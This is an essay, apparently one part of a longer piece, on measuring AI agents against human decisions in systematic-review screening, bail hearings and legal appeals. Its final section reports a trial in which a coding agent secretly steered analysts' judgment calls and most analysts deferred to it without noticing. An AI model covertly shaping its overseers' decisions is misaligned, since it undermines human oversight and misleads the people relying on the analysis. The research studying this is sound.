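otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. It wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review. With the new set of studies, the pooled effect became statistically significant in two reviews and lost its significance in one. A small change in the data can tip a result that was already close to the threshold, so these three changes don't necessarily mean that doctors had been using the wrong treatments.

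People were still needed to reach these results. Two people reviewed every discrepancy between otto-SR and the original reviews and checked the output used in the new analyses. According to the first abstract, language models could "autonomously conduct and update systematic reviews with superhuman performance". The later version mentions the human checks and omits "autonomously" and "superhuman". Cao still called the performance superhuman in a May 2026 conference abstract.

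The rerun also casts doubt on the first test. If the researchers had scored these 12 reviews against the original decisions, as they did in the screening test, at least 50 of the 114 correct inclusions would have counted as errors.

Independent researchers have had little chance to check otto-SR. UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a page for health librarians, reports that the developers had not released it to the public as of 2026. The newer evidence comes from other systems.

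### How a faulty reference distorts a score

Suppose 100 of 10,000 papers are eligible. The original reviewers included 80 of these and 10 ineligible papers, and those 90 papers become the reference standard. A careful agent includes 76 of the 80, 19 of the 20 that the reviewers missed, and nothing else. A copying agent repeats the reviewers' decisions but leaves out four of the 80 eligible papers they included.

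| | Sensitivity by the reference | True sensitivity | Precision by the reference | True precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful agent | 84% | 95% | 80% | 100% |
| Copying agent | 96% | 76% | 100% | 88% |

Precision is the share of included papers that are eligible. On this measure, the careful agent loses points for correcting the reviewers' mistakes, while the copying agent gains points for repeating them. Specificity is barely affected. The careful agent still scores 99.8%, because only 19 of the 9,910 supposedly ineligible papers count as its false inclusions.

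When a review has few eligible papers, even a small number of errors in the reference can greatly affect measured sensitivity. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* tested three models on five reviews with 20 to 70 eligible studies each. In the review with 20, a single paper changes sensitivity by five percentage points.

Lawyers faced the same problem around 2010, when they began using software to help decide which documents a company must hand over in a legal dispute. Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010) had two teams of trained reviewers re-review 5,000 documents from a finished merger investigation, and the teams agreed with each other on only about 70%. In the TREC Legal Track, a research contest for such software, participants could appeal reviewers' decisions to a senior lawyer, who overturned many of them. Grossman and Cormack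 (2011) used the corrected decisions as the reference and found that two of the best software-assisted teams had identified about 77% of the relevant documents on average, compared with about 59% for manual review. But participants had no reason to appeal errors in their favour, so those errors could remain in the reference.

Medical reviewers also make many errors. *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, a 2020 study of reviews by pairs of people, estimated that about 11% of papers were misclassified. In those reviews, a paper went forward if either person included it, so a wrong exclusion was detected only if the other person had included the paper. *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, a randomised trial, gave each participant 100 abstracts. The 13% figure also depends on the two published reviews used as the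 reference.

### Newer tests show a smaller lead

Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, registered their plans in advance and ran their test within a real review of what people's gaze means to others. The review lead, a team of four trained students and several language-model set-ups screened the same 1,131 papers by the same criteria. The students divided the papers among themselves.

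| | Papers kept for full-text reading | Known eligible papers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Review lead | 42.2% | 82.9% |
| Four students | 45.0% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4, about 100 papers per file | 43.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4, all papers in one file | 34.6% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1, about 100 papers per file | 56.7% | 83.9% |

GPT-5.4 did about as well as people when it received the papers in smaller files. It also agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. The lead and the students agreed on 72.8% of papers, and GPT-5.4 agreed with the lead on 71.2% and with the students on 74.0%.

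GPT-5.4 is newer than the model that screened papers for otto-SR, so the model's age can't explain why its lead over people disappeared. The topic may be part of the explanation, because deciding whether a study treats gaze as socially meaningful takes interpretation, while many medical reviews have clearer criteria, such as randomised trials of a named drug. The drop from 82.6% to 66.8% also suggests that much depends on how an organiser hands over the papers, although Figalová and colleagues didn't vary this in isolation.

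The reference in this study also came from a human. The lead alone read the full texts and decided which papers were eligible, which may have favoured the lead's own screening decisions. The lead read only the papers that at least one of four chosen workflows had kept. The other 209 had no verified answer, and Figalová and colleagues rightly don't count them as correct exclusions. A later GPT-5.4 run kept 13 of these, and when the researchers rechecked them, they could not rule out two from the title and abstract.

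High sensitivity can also come with low precision. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (2025) tested models on 23 Cochrane reviews. On a balanced sample of 800 papers, the highest sensitivity was 100% for a model and 77.5% for a person. On the full search results of 119,695 papers, precision for the best set-ups fell to between 0.4% and 9.6%, so people would have to read about 10 to 250 selected papers for each eligible one.

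Many published scores don't reflect the harm of missing relevant studies. Madeyski and colleagues examined 29 papers on screening with language models. Only seven reported the full table of right and wrong decisions, and none of the five that claimed to save work assigned a penalty to missed studies. In one benchmark, a model that excluded every paper was still 96.2% accurate.

A trial described in slides hosted by the National Academies may provide a stronger test. Its organisers plan to randomly assign conventional, semi-automated and fully automated methods to screening and extraction tasks in 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews.

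### Blind adjudication

An adjudicator can correct a faulty reference but may favour one side. Someone who expects the agent to be wrong will look harder for its mistakes, and a developer may look less hard. In blind adjudication, the adjudicator doesn't know who made each decision. The organiser can label the decisions A and B in random order, and have the adjudicator apply the criteria to the paper before seeing either decision.

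It is easy to hide whether a person or a model made a screening decision when the decision is only "include" or "exclude", but harder when it comes with written reasons, because a model's explanations may be longer or more polished than a person's.

Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, examined 108 disagreements between people and language models in six software engineering reviews, without blinding. They attributed at most five to human error, and only after the people had seen the model's reasons and changed their minds. The people were judging their own earlier decisions, which may have made them slow to admit mistakes. Seeing the model's reasons could also have led them to change decisions they would otherwise have kept, so a blind judge might have found either more or fewer human errors.

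Some of the 108 disagreements came from the instructions. In one review, a paper had to meet only one of two criteria, but the models sometimes required both. In another, a model excluded a study at Volvo Trucks because it did not classify the company as part of the software industry, while the researcher counted any company that develops software. An adjudicator can settle this dispute only by deciding what the criterion should have said. The organiser should then correct the instructions and run the comparison again. Otherwise, the agent is penalised for not following a rule it was never given.

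Sending only the disagreements between the agent and the human screeners to adjudication leaves a bias, even if the judge is blind and makes no mistakes. The judge can correct cases where the agent was wrongly marked as mistaken, but never sees the errors that the agent and the people both made, so adjudication can only raise the agent's score or leave it unchanged. Of two equally accurate agents, the one whose errors match the people's more often will score higher, unless the judge also reviews a random sample of the cases where the agent and the people agreed.

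The same bias affects Cao and colleagues' rerun. People checked only the discrepancies between otto-SR and the original reviewers, so any eligible study that both had excluded was left out of the count, and the true number of eligible studies may be higher than 114.

Corrections prompted by one agent can also disadvantage the next. Suppose an adjudicator adds ten missed papers to the reference because the first agent found them. A second agent that finds ten other missed papers gets no credit for them until someone adjudicates its disputes too. This happened to the late GPT-5.4 run in Figalová and colleagues' study, where none of the run's 13 extra papers could count in its favour.

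### Estimating error rates without a reference

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each decision-maker's error rates from the decisions alone. In one of their examples, five anaesthetists judged how fit 45 patients were for a general anaesthetic, and nobody knew the right answers. But if four anaesthetists usually agree and the fifth often differs, the fifth probably makes more errors.

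The method assumes that each case has a true answer. Let $p_j$ be the share of cases whose true answer is $j$, and let $\pi^{(k)}_{jl}$ be the probability that decider $k$ answers $l$ when the truth is $j$. If $x_{ik}$ is decider $k$'s answer on case $i$, the probability of all $K$ answers on that case is

$$P(x_{i1},\dots,x_{iK}) = \sum_j p_j \prod_{k=1}^{K} \pi^{(k)}_{j,x_{ik}}$$

The method looks for the values of $p$ and $\pi$ that make the observed answers most probable:

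1. Start with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote.
2. Work out $p$ and each decider's error rates as if the guess were correct.
3. Use these rates to calculate how probable each possible answer is for each case.
4. Repeat the last two steps, with the probabilities in place of the guess, until the numbers stop changing.

For example, suppose the estimates have settled at these values. One paper in 20 is eligible. Two people each include 80% of eligible papers and an agent includes 95%, and all three include 5% of ineligible ones. One person and the agent include a certain paper, and the other person excludes it. The two terms of the sum are

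$$0.05 \times 0.80 \times 0.20 \times 0.95 = 0.0076$$

if the paper is eligible, and

$$0.95 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 \approx 0.0023$$

if it isn't. The paper is therefore eligible with a probability of 0.0076 / (0.0076 + 0.0023), or about 77%. If only the agent had included it, the probability would be about 4%.

This method needs at least three deciders, so one person and one agent are not enough. With yes-or-no decisions, each decider has two unknown error rates, and the share of eligible papers is also unknown. Two deciders therefore leave five unknowns, but their two-by-two table gives only three independent numbers. A third decider raises both counts to seven. In *Using a large language model as a third reviewer* (Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues, 2026), two people and GPT-5 screened full texts by the same criteria, which is a suitable design. The analyst also has to assume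 that the deciders do better than chance, because the data would fit equally well if every answer meant its opposite.

The product in the formula depends on the stronger assumption that the deciders err independently once the true answer is fixed. On an eligible paper, for example, one decider's mistake must not make another's more likely. A vague abstract or a badly worded criterion can break this assumption by leading deciders to the same mistake, which the method then counts as the right answer. With only three deciders, the estimates use all seven numbers, so none are left to test the assumption.

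Figalová and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 twice with the same files and instructions, and their data show how wrong the estimates can be. Of the 316 known eligible papers, both runs kept 247, the first run alone kept 14, the second alone kept 15, and both missed 40. If the runs had erred independently, both would have missed only about one paper (14 × 15 / 247).

Now suppose an analyst applies the method to the first run, the rerun and the review lead. Let $J$ be a decider's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect decisions. With yes-or-no decisions and a share $p$ of eligible papers, independence implies that the covariance between deciders $a$ and $b$ is

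$$\operatorname{cov}(a,b) = p(1-p)J_aJ_b$$

The covariance is the share of papers that both keep, minus the share they would both keep by chance. It is 0.205 for the two runs and 0.101 for the first run and the lead. Dividing one by the other cancels everything except the rerun's $J$ and the lead's:

$$\frac{J_{\text{rerun}}}{J_{\text{lead}}} = \frac{0.205}{0.101} \approx 2.0$$

The rerun and the lead each kept 262 of the 316 known eligible papers, and the rerun kept slightly more ineligible ones. Yet the method would rate the rerun as twice as good as the lead at telling eligible papers from ineligible ones. The lead's role in setting the reference may explain some of the small difference in ineligible papers kept, but it is unlikely to hide a twofold advantage for the rerun.

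An analyst should therefore count repeated runs of one model as a single decider. Different models may also share errors because they learned from much of the same text, and two people from one team may misread the criteria in the same way. In *ReviewPilot* (2026), an agent's kappa with each of two people on 87 biomedical papers was higher than the people's kappa with each other. The agent may have been more accurate than either person, or it may have shared some errors with each, and agreement alone can't show which. Blind adjudication of a random sample of the papers, including those on which all three agreed, could distinguish these explanations.

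## Court decisions, where outcomes are missing or the right answer is disputed

An adjudicator can read a disputed paper and decide whether it meets a review's criteria, but nobody can find out whether a defendant jailed before trial would have committed a crime if released. In appeals, judges can disagree about the right decision even with the whole file in front of them.

### Judges who sometimes saw a recommendation

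After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge holds a hearing and chooses a condition of release, either a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or cash bail, which requires the person to deposit a set amount with the court. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a scoring formula that estimates the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. It uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender. Another formula turns the scores into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail.

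Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, tested the PSA in a field experiment. They analysed 1,891 first arrests, and in a random half of these the judge saw the recommendation before deciding. The judge always had the final say, but the formula gives a recommendation for every case, including those where the judge didn't see it. The researchers could therefore compare the judge alone, the judge with the algorithm, and the algorithm alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues report how often the judge and the algorithm agreed:

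| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Judge chose a signature bond, algorithm chose cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge chose cash bail, algorithm chose a signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Total | 943 | 948 |

When the judge saw the recommendation, the agreement rate rose from 69.9% to 75.5%, and Cohen's kappa rose from about 0.30 to 0.43. The judge required cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way, so the recommendation seems to have changed who got cash bail more than how many did.

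To tell whether the decisions improved, the researchers need to count two kinds of error: signature bonds for people who then commit a new crime, and cash bail for people who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. They can see the first kind in arrest records but can't directly see the second.

### Selective outcomes

Outcomes are selective when we can observe them only for cases that received a certain decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this the selective labels problem. It is easiest to see in a simplified court that either releases or detains people.

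Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 people and 14 of them reoffend, a failure rate of 20%. An algorithm would have released 80 people. The judge also released 60 of these, and 10 of the 60 reoffended. The judge detained the other 20, so nobody knows whether they would have reoffended. If none would have, the algorithm's failure rate is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%. If all would have, it is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. The judge's 20% lies between these figures, so we can't tell from the data which is better.

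The algorithm has the lower failure rate if fewer than 6 of the 20 would have reoffended. About 17% of the 60 people whom both would release reoffended, and at that rate 3 or 4 of the 20 would have too. But the rate among the 20 could be higher, because the judge may have detained them based on information the algorithm didn't have, such as a threat made in the courtroom.

The failure rate also ignores people whom the court detained unnecessarily. Suppose both kinds of error count equally. The judge released 10 people whom the algorithm would have detained, and 4 of them reoffended, so the algorithm makes 6 errors on this group and the judge makes 4. If $k$ of the 20 disputed detainees would have reoffended, the algorithm makes $k$ errors on them and the judge makes $20-k$. The algorithm's total minus the judge's is

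$$2 + k - (20-k) = 2k - 18$$

By this count, the algorithm does better if $k$ is below 9 rather than below 6. So even if we knew what the 20 would have done, whether the algorithm does better could depend on the measure.

### What randomisation adds

Suppose the judge decides another 100 cases with the algorithm's recommendation for each, and that cases were randomly assigned to the groups. A real study would need much larger groups, so that they don't differ much by chance.

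| | Released | Reoffended | Did not reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 70 | 14 | 56 |
| Judge with algorithm | 76 | 15 | 61 |

Because the groups are alike, each contains about the same number $G$ of people who would stay out of trouble if released. Nobody knows $G$, but it cancels out. The judge alone detained $G - 56$ of these people and the judge with the algorithm detained $G - 61$, so the difference is

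$$(G - 61) - (G - 56) = -5$$

The recommendations prevented five unnecessary detentions and led to one more release followed by a crime. The researchers still can't calculate either error rate, but they know that errors fell by four per 100 cases.

The experiment also narrows the range of possible failure rates for the algorithm alone. Each group has about 80 people whom the algorithm would release. Suppose the judge who saw the recommendations released 72 of these 80, and 13 reoffended. Only 8 outcomes are now missing, so the algorithm's failure rate lies between 13 and 21 out of 80, or 16% to 26%. The range between these limits, which are called bounds, still includes the judge's 20% but is much narrower than 12.5% to 37.5%.

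This reasoning assumes that the recommendation affects people only through the judge's decision. That assumption could fail if the judge told defendants their scores and this changed their behaviour. The reasoning also assumes that recommendations in earlier cases don't affect how the judge decides later cases without one. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this second assumption more plausible.

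### What happened in Dane County

The recommendations made no statistically significant difference to the judge's error rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues' supplement gives a standard error of 3.6 percentage points for the difference, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 7 points on either side of the estimate. Their calculations imply that an experiment with 2,000 cases would have only a 30% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points. The result is good evidence against a large improvement but can't rule out a useful small one.

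The difference in error rates between the judge and the algorithm alone can only be bounded, because some outcomes are missing. The outcome is on record when the judge chose a signature bond and the algorithm would have required cash bail. It is missing for the 89 cases (9.4% of the group) in which the judge, deciding alone, required cash bail and the algorithm would not have. In each of these cases either the judge or the algorithm was wrong, so the difference could lie anywhere in a range about 19 percentage points wide. Data from the other group, in which the judge saw the algorithm's recommendation, narrow the range to 15 points or less, because the judge gave signature bonds to more of the people for whom the algorithm would not have required cash bail.

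The bounds were narrow enough to show that the algorithm would have required unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. The two generally did not differ significantly in how often they chose a signature bond that was followed by a new crime. Which one is better overall therefore depends on how bad each error is. If unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new crime, the judge is better. At lower ratios, the data don't show which is better.

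The supplement also compares the judge with a policy of giving everyone a signature bond and never requiring cash bail. This policy does better than the judge if unnecessary cash bail is more than about twice as bad as the other error. A court that weighs the errors this way should prefer the judge to the algorithm, but should prefer the policy to either. Much of the judge's advantage may therefore come from being more lenient than the algorithm, which recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge required it in 25%.

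The researchers also tested a language model, Llama 3, with a prompt that described each person by 12 characteristics and asked for a decision and an explanation. It too would have required unnecessary cash bail much more often than the judge. Llama 3 is long out of date, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

A judge at a hearing can learn things that the PSA and Llama 3 weren't given, such as whether the person has a job or a relative who will bring them to court. So the cases were not strictly matched. The experiment compares two ways of deciding as a court might use them. It can't show whether a judge would do better than an algorithm if both had only the same 12 facts, or how well a modern agent would do with a transcript of the hearing.

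Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the results as an illustration of their method, since they had interim data from only about 40% of the enrolled cases. Their definition of a right decision is also narrow, because it considers only what the person would do on a signature bond. If someone would commit a crime either way, requiring cash bail counts as correct even though it would not prevent the crime. Cash bail also does not always mean jail, since some people pay it.

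The researchers also looked for cases in which showing the judge the recommendation would help. The best rule they found was to show it only for people with fairly high scores for both missing court and committing a new crime, as well as a warning for violence. This would lower the error rate by only about one percentage point compared with never showing it.

### The same gap in other shadow comparisons

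In shadow mode, only the human's decision takes effect, so a shadow trial is like the half of the experiment in which the judge saw no recommendation. If the human refuses a share $u$ of all cases that the agent would accept, and the outcomes of refused cases stay hidden, the difference between their error rates can only be placed within a range of width

$$2u$$

Suppose a clerk refuses 60 of 1,000 refunds as suspected fraud, and an agent would have paid them. The range is then 12 points wide, far more than the 3-point gap between the clerk's 8% error rate and the agent's 5% in the earlier example. An organiser can calculate $u$ after a few weeks and see whether outcomes can settle the comparison.

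Ben-Michael and colleagues also applied their method to 3,521 offenders in Pennsylvania, where judges had never seen the algorithm's predictions. In 27% of cases, the judge had imprisoned someone whom the algorithm expected not to be arrested again, which gives a range about 53 points wide. All the estimated bounds included zero, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the judges or the algorithm was more accurate.

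An organiser can narrow the range by showing the agent's recommendation to the human in a random share of cases, as in Dane County. The human baseline should then come from the cases where the human didn't see the recommendation. A shop can also pay a random 10 of the 60 disputed refunds and see how many turn out to be fraudulent, but a court can't release people it considers dangerous just to see what they do.

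Differences between judges can also help with missing outcomes. If courts randomly assign cases to a strict or a lenient judge, the lenient judge's releases show what some defendants do when released, even though the strict judge would have detained them. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that such studies usually assume monotonicity, meaning here that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would. This assumption fails if one judge is strict about drugs and the other about violence.

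### Federal judges and language models on the same case

A bail decision has a right answer that somebody could in principle discover, but an appeal may not be followed by any event that could show who was right.

In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real war crimes appeal from an international tribunal, with small changes. Across versions of the file, they varied a weak precedent and whether the defendant was sympathetic, which is legally irrelevant. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. MindBlog's *Decision-making* (2017) reports that the precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, while the defendant's characteristics had a large one. With only about eight judges per version, however, the experiment could easily have missed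 a modest effect of precedent.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o under nearly identical conditions. Like the law students in the original experiment, the model was strongly affected by precedent and not by sympathy. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model act more like the judges, but none worked.

In a second experiment, reported in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) asked 61 federal judges whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to an ordinary car accident. The choice mattered because one state's law appeared to cap the injured person's damages. Judges sitting in Wyoming had to follow a rule, which is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. Judges in South Dakota had to follow a standard, which leaves more room for judgement. They had to apply the law of the state with the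 most significant relationship to the case.

Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions. They found no effect of sympathy, so they did not reproduce the main result of the war crimes experiment. In a summary for a legal blog, they added that the decisions were less predictable than they had expected, even under clear rules.

*Silicon Formalism*, the follow-up to *Judge AI*, gave language models this accident case. According to passages quoted on Hacker News, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law every time, under both the rule and the standard. Some other models departed from it, as the judges did.

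A perfect score across many runs on versions of the same accident shows that a model handles that accident reliably, but not that it would handle other legal questions equally well. Klerman and Spamann had also published their experiment before these models appeared, so the models may have learned from the paper. One Hacker News commenter objected that federal judges leave technical questions like this to their clerks and concentrate on harder ones. If so, the judges were at a disadvantage similar to that of Microsoft's physicians.

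### Error or discretion

Following Klerman and Spamann, *Silicon Formalism* calls every departure from the law an error, but it warns that a judge who departs from a standard may be using the discretion the standard allows. Both readings have good arguments behind them.

Some departures were plainly mistakes. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a 2026 lecture by Posner, reports that judges in the accident experiment occasionally got the facts or the law wrong. Sympathy for a defendant is also a poor reason to decide an appeal, since people with the same legal claim should not get different results because one is more likeable. On this reading, a model that follows the rules would be a useful check on judges.

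On the other reading, judges sometimes depart from a rule because following it would produce a bad result. In an earlier draft, Klerman and Spamann report that many judges awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap. A judge may think it unfair that an injured person gets less money because the accident happened on one side of a state line. Posner also points out that law students follow rules as strictly as the models do, and few people would want students as judges.

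Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026) describes three kinds of cases in which judges must use their own judgement. In the first, new technology or social change produces facts that the law didn't anticipate. In the second, the facts are settled, but the legal standard doesn't determine whether they meet it. In the third, the judge must weigh considerations that have no common measure. If a model gives the same answer every time in such a case, that consistency doesn't make the answer right.

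Researchers could do more to separate errors from deliberate departures:

| Test | If the departures are errors | If they are deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Give judges more time and a clerk's memo on the law | They become rarer | They remain |
| Give the same judge the same file a year later | They often disappear | They mostly recur |
| Ask a neutral person to point out the departure | The judge corrects it | The judge defends it |
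| Compare a rule with a standard | They appear under both | They are more common under the standard |
| Look at who benefits | Neither side, on average | Mostly one side |

The existing evidence on the last two tests is mixed. The passages from *Silicon Formalism* report that judges followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, as one would expect if they were using discretion, but the difference was not statistically significant. Judges also departed from the rule, which gave them little discretion. Spamann and Klerman found that judges favoured the injured person under both the rule and the standard, which random slips would not explain. But Spamann and Klerman also found that judges who were supposed to apply the standard often decided as if the Wyoming rule applied, which looks more like habit or confusion than deliberate use of discretion.

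None of these tests can show that a deliberate departure was legitimate. A judge who always favours injured people may do so on purpose, defend it well and still be biased. Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026) summarises an article by the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, who argues that anyone who says AI improves judging assumes an ideal of good judging. A panel of experienced judges could assess whether each decision and its reasons are acceptable, without knowing whether a judge or a model made it. This would at least stop the panel from calling a departure discretion when a judge makes it and an error when a model does.

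Written reasons are imperfect evidence of how a decision was made. Posner argues that models give plausible legal arguments that may not be what drove their decisions, and that judges' published opinions can also differ from how they decided.

An organisation that compares an agent with its staff faces a smaller version of this problem, because staff also make sensible exceptions to written rules. It should ask staff who knowingly depart from a rule to record why before they see the agent's decision. It can then add recurring reasons to the agent's instructions. Departures without a recorded reason are more likely to be mistakes.

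### How much judges disagree

Researchers rarely get to measure how often judges disagree on identical files. *The Judge Variable* (2025) explains that judges tend to take offence at the suggestion that their rulings are inconsistent, which makes them hard to recruit. Its alternative is to train a separate model on each judge's past decisions and compare the models on the same case. But if the judges handled different kinds of cases, some of the differences between their models could come from the cases rather than the judges.

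One of the few large measurements dates from 1981, when 208 US federal judges sentenced the defendants in the same 16 invented cases. *Noise* (2021), by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, reports that the judges agreed unanimously on prison in only three of the cases. A single dissenter is enough to break unanimity among 208 people, so the sentence lengths are more informative. The average sentence was 7.0 years, and two judges picked at random would differ by an average of 3.8 years on the same case. Discretion could explain why sentences vary, but it is harder to defend a difference of nearly four years that depends only on which judge hears the case.

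Such disagreement can make a model look better than it is. Suppose 60% of judges would affirm a ruling and 40% would reverse it. Two judges picked at random would agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A model that always affirms would agree with a random judge 60% of the time, which is more often than the judges agree with each other, but only because it always sides with the majority, which may be wrong.

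*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that models disagreed with one another much less than people did on legal questions, even across different model families and prompts. It also cites an earlier study in which three models' answers were 19.7 to 24.1 percentage points from the average human answer, about as far as a typical person's. By contrast, *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that models' legal interpretations were unstable and out of step with people's. A court that tests a model should therefore ask each question in several wordings before treating the model's answer as consistent.

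When one judge in ten misreads a statute, their rulings conflict with those of the other nine, which can alert an appeal court to the error. If a court used one model for every case, the model would repeat the same misreading whenever it applied the statute, and there might be no conflicting rulings to reveal it.

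## Analysts whose judgement has been shaped by the agent

In Dane County, judges agreed with the algorithm more often once they had seen its recommendation. A person who decides after seeing an agent's answer is a weaker check on the agent than one who decides without it, and by how much depends on how readily people follow the agent. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial that measures this. According to Anthropic's own summary, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), the trial tests the assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

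### An analysis with hidden coin flips

Fifty professional analysts worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8. Their client was a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members an advisory service. The board wanted to expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4% and stop it otherwise, but it had not defined productivity. The analysts had to use data on the farms to estimate the gain and recommend what to do.

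*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options for each decision. The figures for how often analysts followed the agent come from a Chinese news article, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

| Decision | Options | Analysts who followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per dollar of operating cost | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | Equal, or by production | 90% |
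| Comparison | Changes over time in enrolled and other farms, or their levels after statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only, or all members | 81% |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row, but each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold.

For every analyst and every decision, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to bring up that option at the right point and make the strongest honest case for it. It was not allowed to invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Another coin flip set which way it would lean on the final recommendation. None of the analysts suspected that the agent's views had been assigned, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne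 es zu merken* (2026).

When an analyst and an agent both choose yield per hectare, nobody can normally tell whether the agent persuaded the analyst or both saw the same good reason. If a coin flip between two options decides the agent's choice, that choice doesn't depend on the analyst's views or the merits of the options. Any agreement beyond 50%, apart from luck, therefore comes from the agent's influence.

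Across the four decisions, analysts followed the agent 86% of the time. The trial's main estimate is the flip rate, the difference that the agent's lean makes to the chance of choosing option A:

$$P(A \mid \text{agent favours } A) - P(A \mid \text{agent favours } B) = 0.86 - 0.14 = 0.72$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 0.83. If nobody picked an option just to defy the agent, the coin determined 72% of the decisions. In the other 28%, the analyst would have made the same choice however the coin landed, and matched the agent half the time by chance.

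Cohen's kappa is also 0.72 here, because chance agreement with a coin flip is always 50%. In this trial it measures only deference, although the same value would be reassuring between two clerks working separately.

### Changed minds and the final recommendation

In 38 cases, the analyst had taken a side before the agent gave its view. Analysts switched sides in 60% of the cases where the agent then disagreed, compared with 6% where it agreed. 新智元 describes one analyst who spent more than 40 minutes reading the material and writing a plan before turning to the agent. The agent argued against two of the plan's choices, and the analyst accepted its recommendation.

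More often, the analyst had no earlier view to change. The agent gave its opinion first on 77% of decisions, and on 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) adds that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect.

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expansion, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured stopping. The estimated effect was 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). The agent's lean also made analysts 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate, but this result was even less certain (p = 0.110).

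By that stage the analysts had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold, which left less to argue about. But the estimate depended on the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, which way the agent leaned on those choices predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or stop the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. A manager who reviewed only the final recommendation would see the step where the agent was least persuasive, after it had already shaped the estimate.

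### Reasons and confidence

Afterwards, a questionnaire asked the analysts, who could not look back at the chat, why they had chosen each option over the other. 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Yet they recalled most of their decisions accurately. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The 15% may understate how many analysts knew where their arguments came from, because the analysts were asked for their reasons, not their sources. Repeating a good argument is also not dishonest. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. The difference matters less for oversight than it might seem, because either way the analyst's signature adds little independent evidence that the choice was right.

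Asking analysts how confident they were would not have exposed the deference either. On a scale from 0 (no better than a coin flip) to 100 (willing to stake one's professional reputation), analysts who followed every lean averaged 71 and the others 73.

### What the trial cannot show

The researchers told the agent to take a side, and an agent without that instruction might argue less persistently. It would still have preferences, though. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

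In ordinary use, then, the agent would push most analysts the same way. Suppose two analysts use an agent with the same leanings, and each independently follows it 86% of the time. They will agree on 76% of decisions (0.86² + 0.14²), and on all four decisions about a third of the time. If each tossed a coin, they would agree on all four only 6% of the time. The researchers warn of such false consensus, according to IT之家. A manager who commissioned two reports to get a second opinion could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation.

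According to KIberblick, the researchers state other limits. They used one task with synthetic data, and the participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming. Almost a third had two years or less of experience in analysis. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

The trial can't measure how often people accept wrong answers, because both options on every decision were defensible. An analyst who defers to the agent on how to weight farms might still reject a formula with an error in it. Most research on over-reliance uses tasks with right answers, so researchers can count how often people accept bad advice and reject good advice. Herdağdelen and colleagues chose judgement calls because they expect these to become a larger part of experts' work.

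Another 11 analysts chose to work without AI, and six of them made serious errors in method or code, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with the agent. This is weak evidence of how much the agent helped, because people who choose to avoid AI may differ in other ways. But it is a reason not to assume that analysts working independently of the agent would do better.

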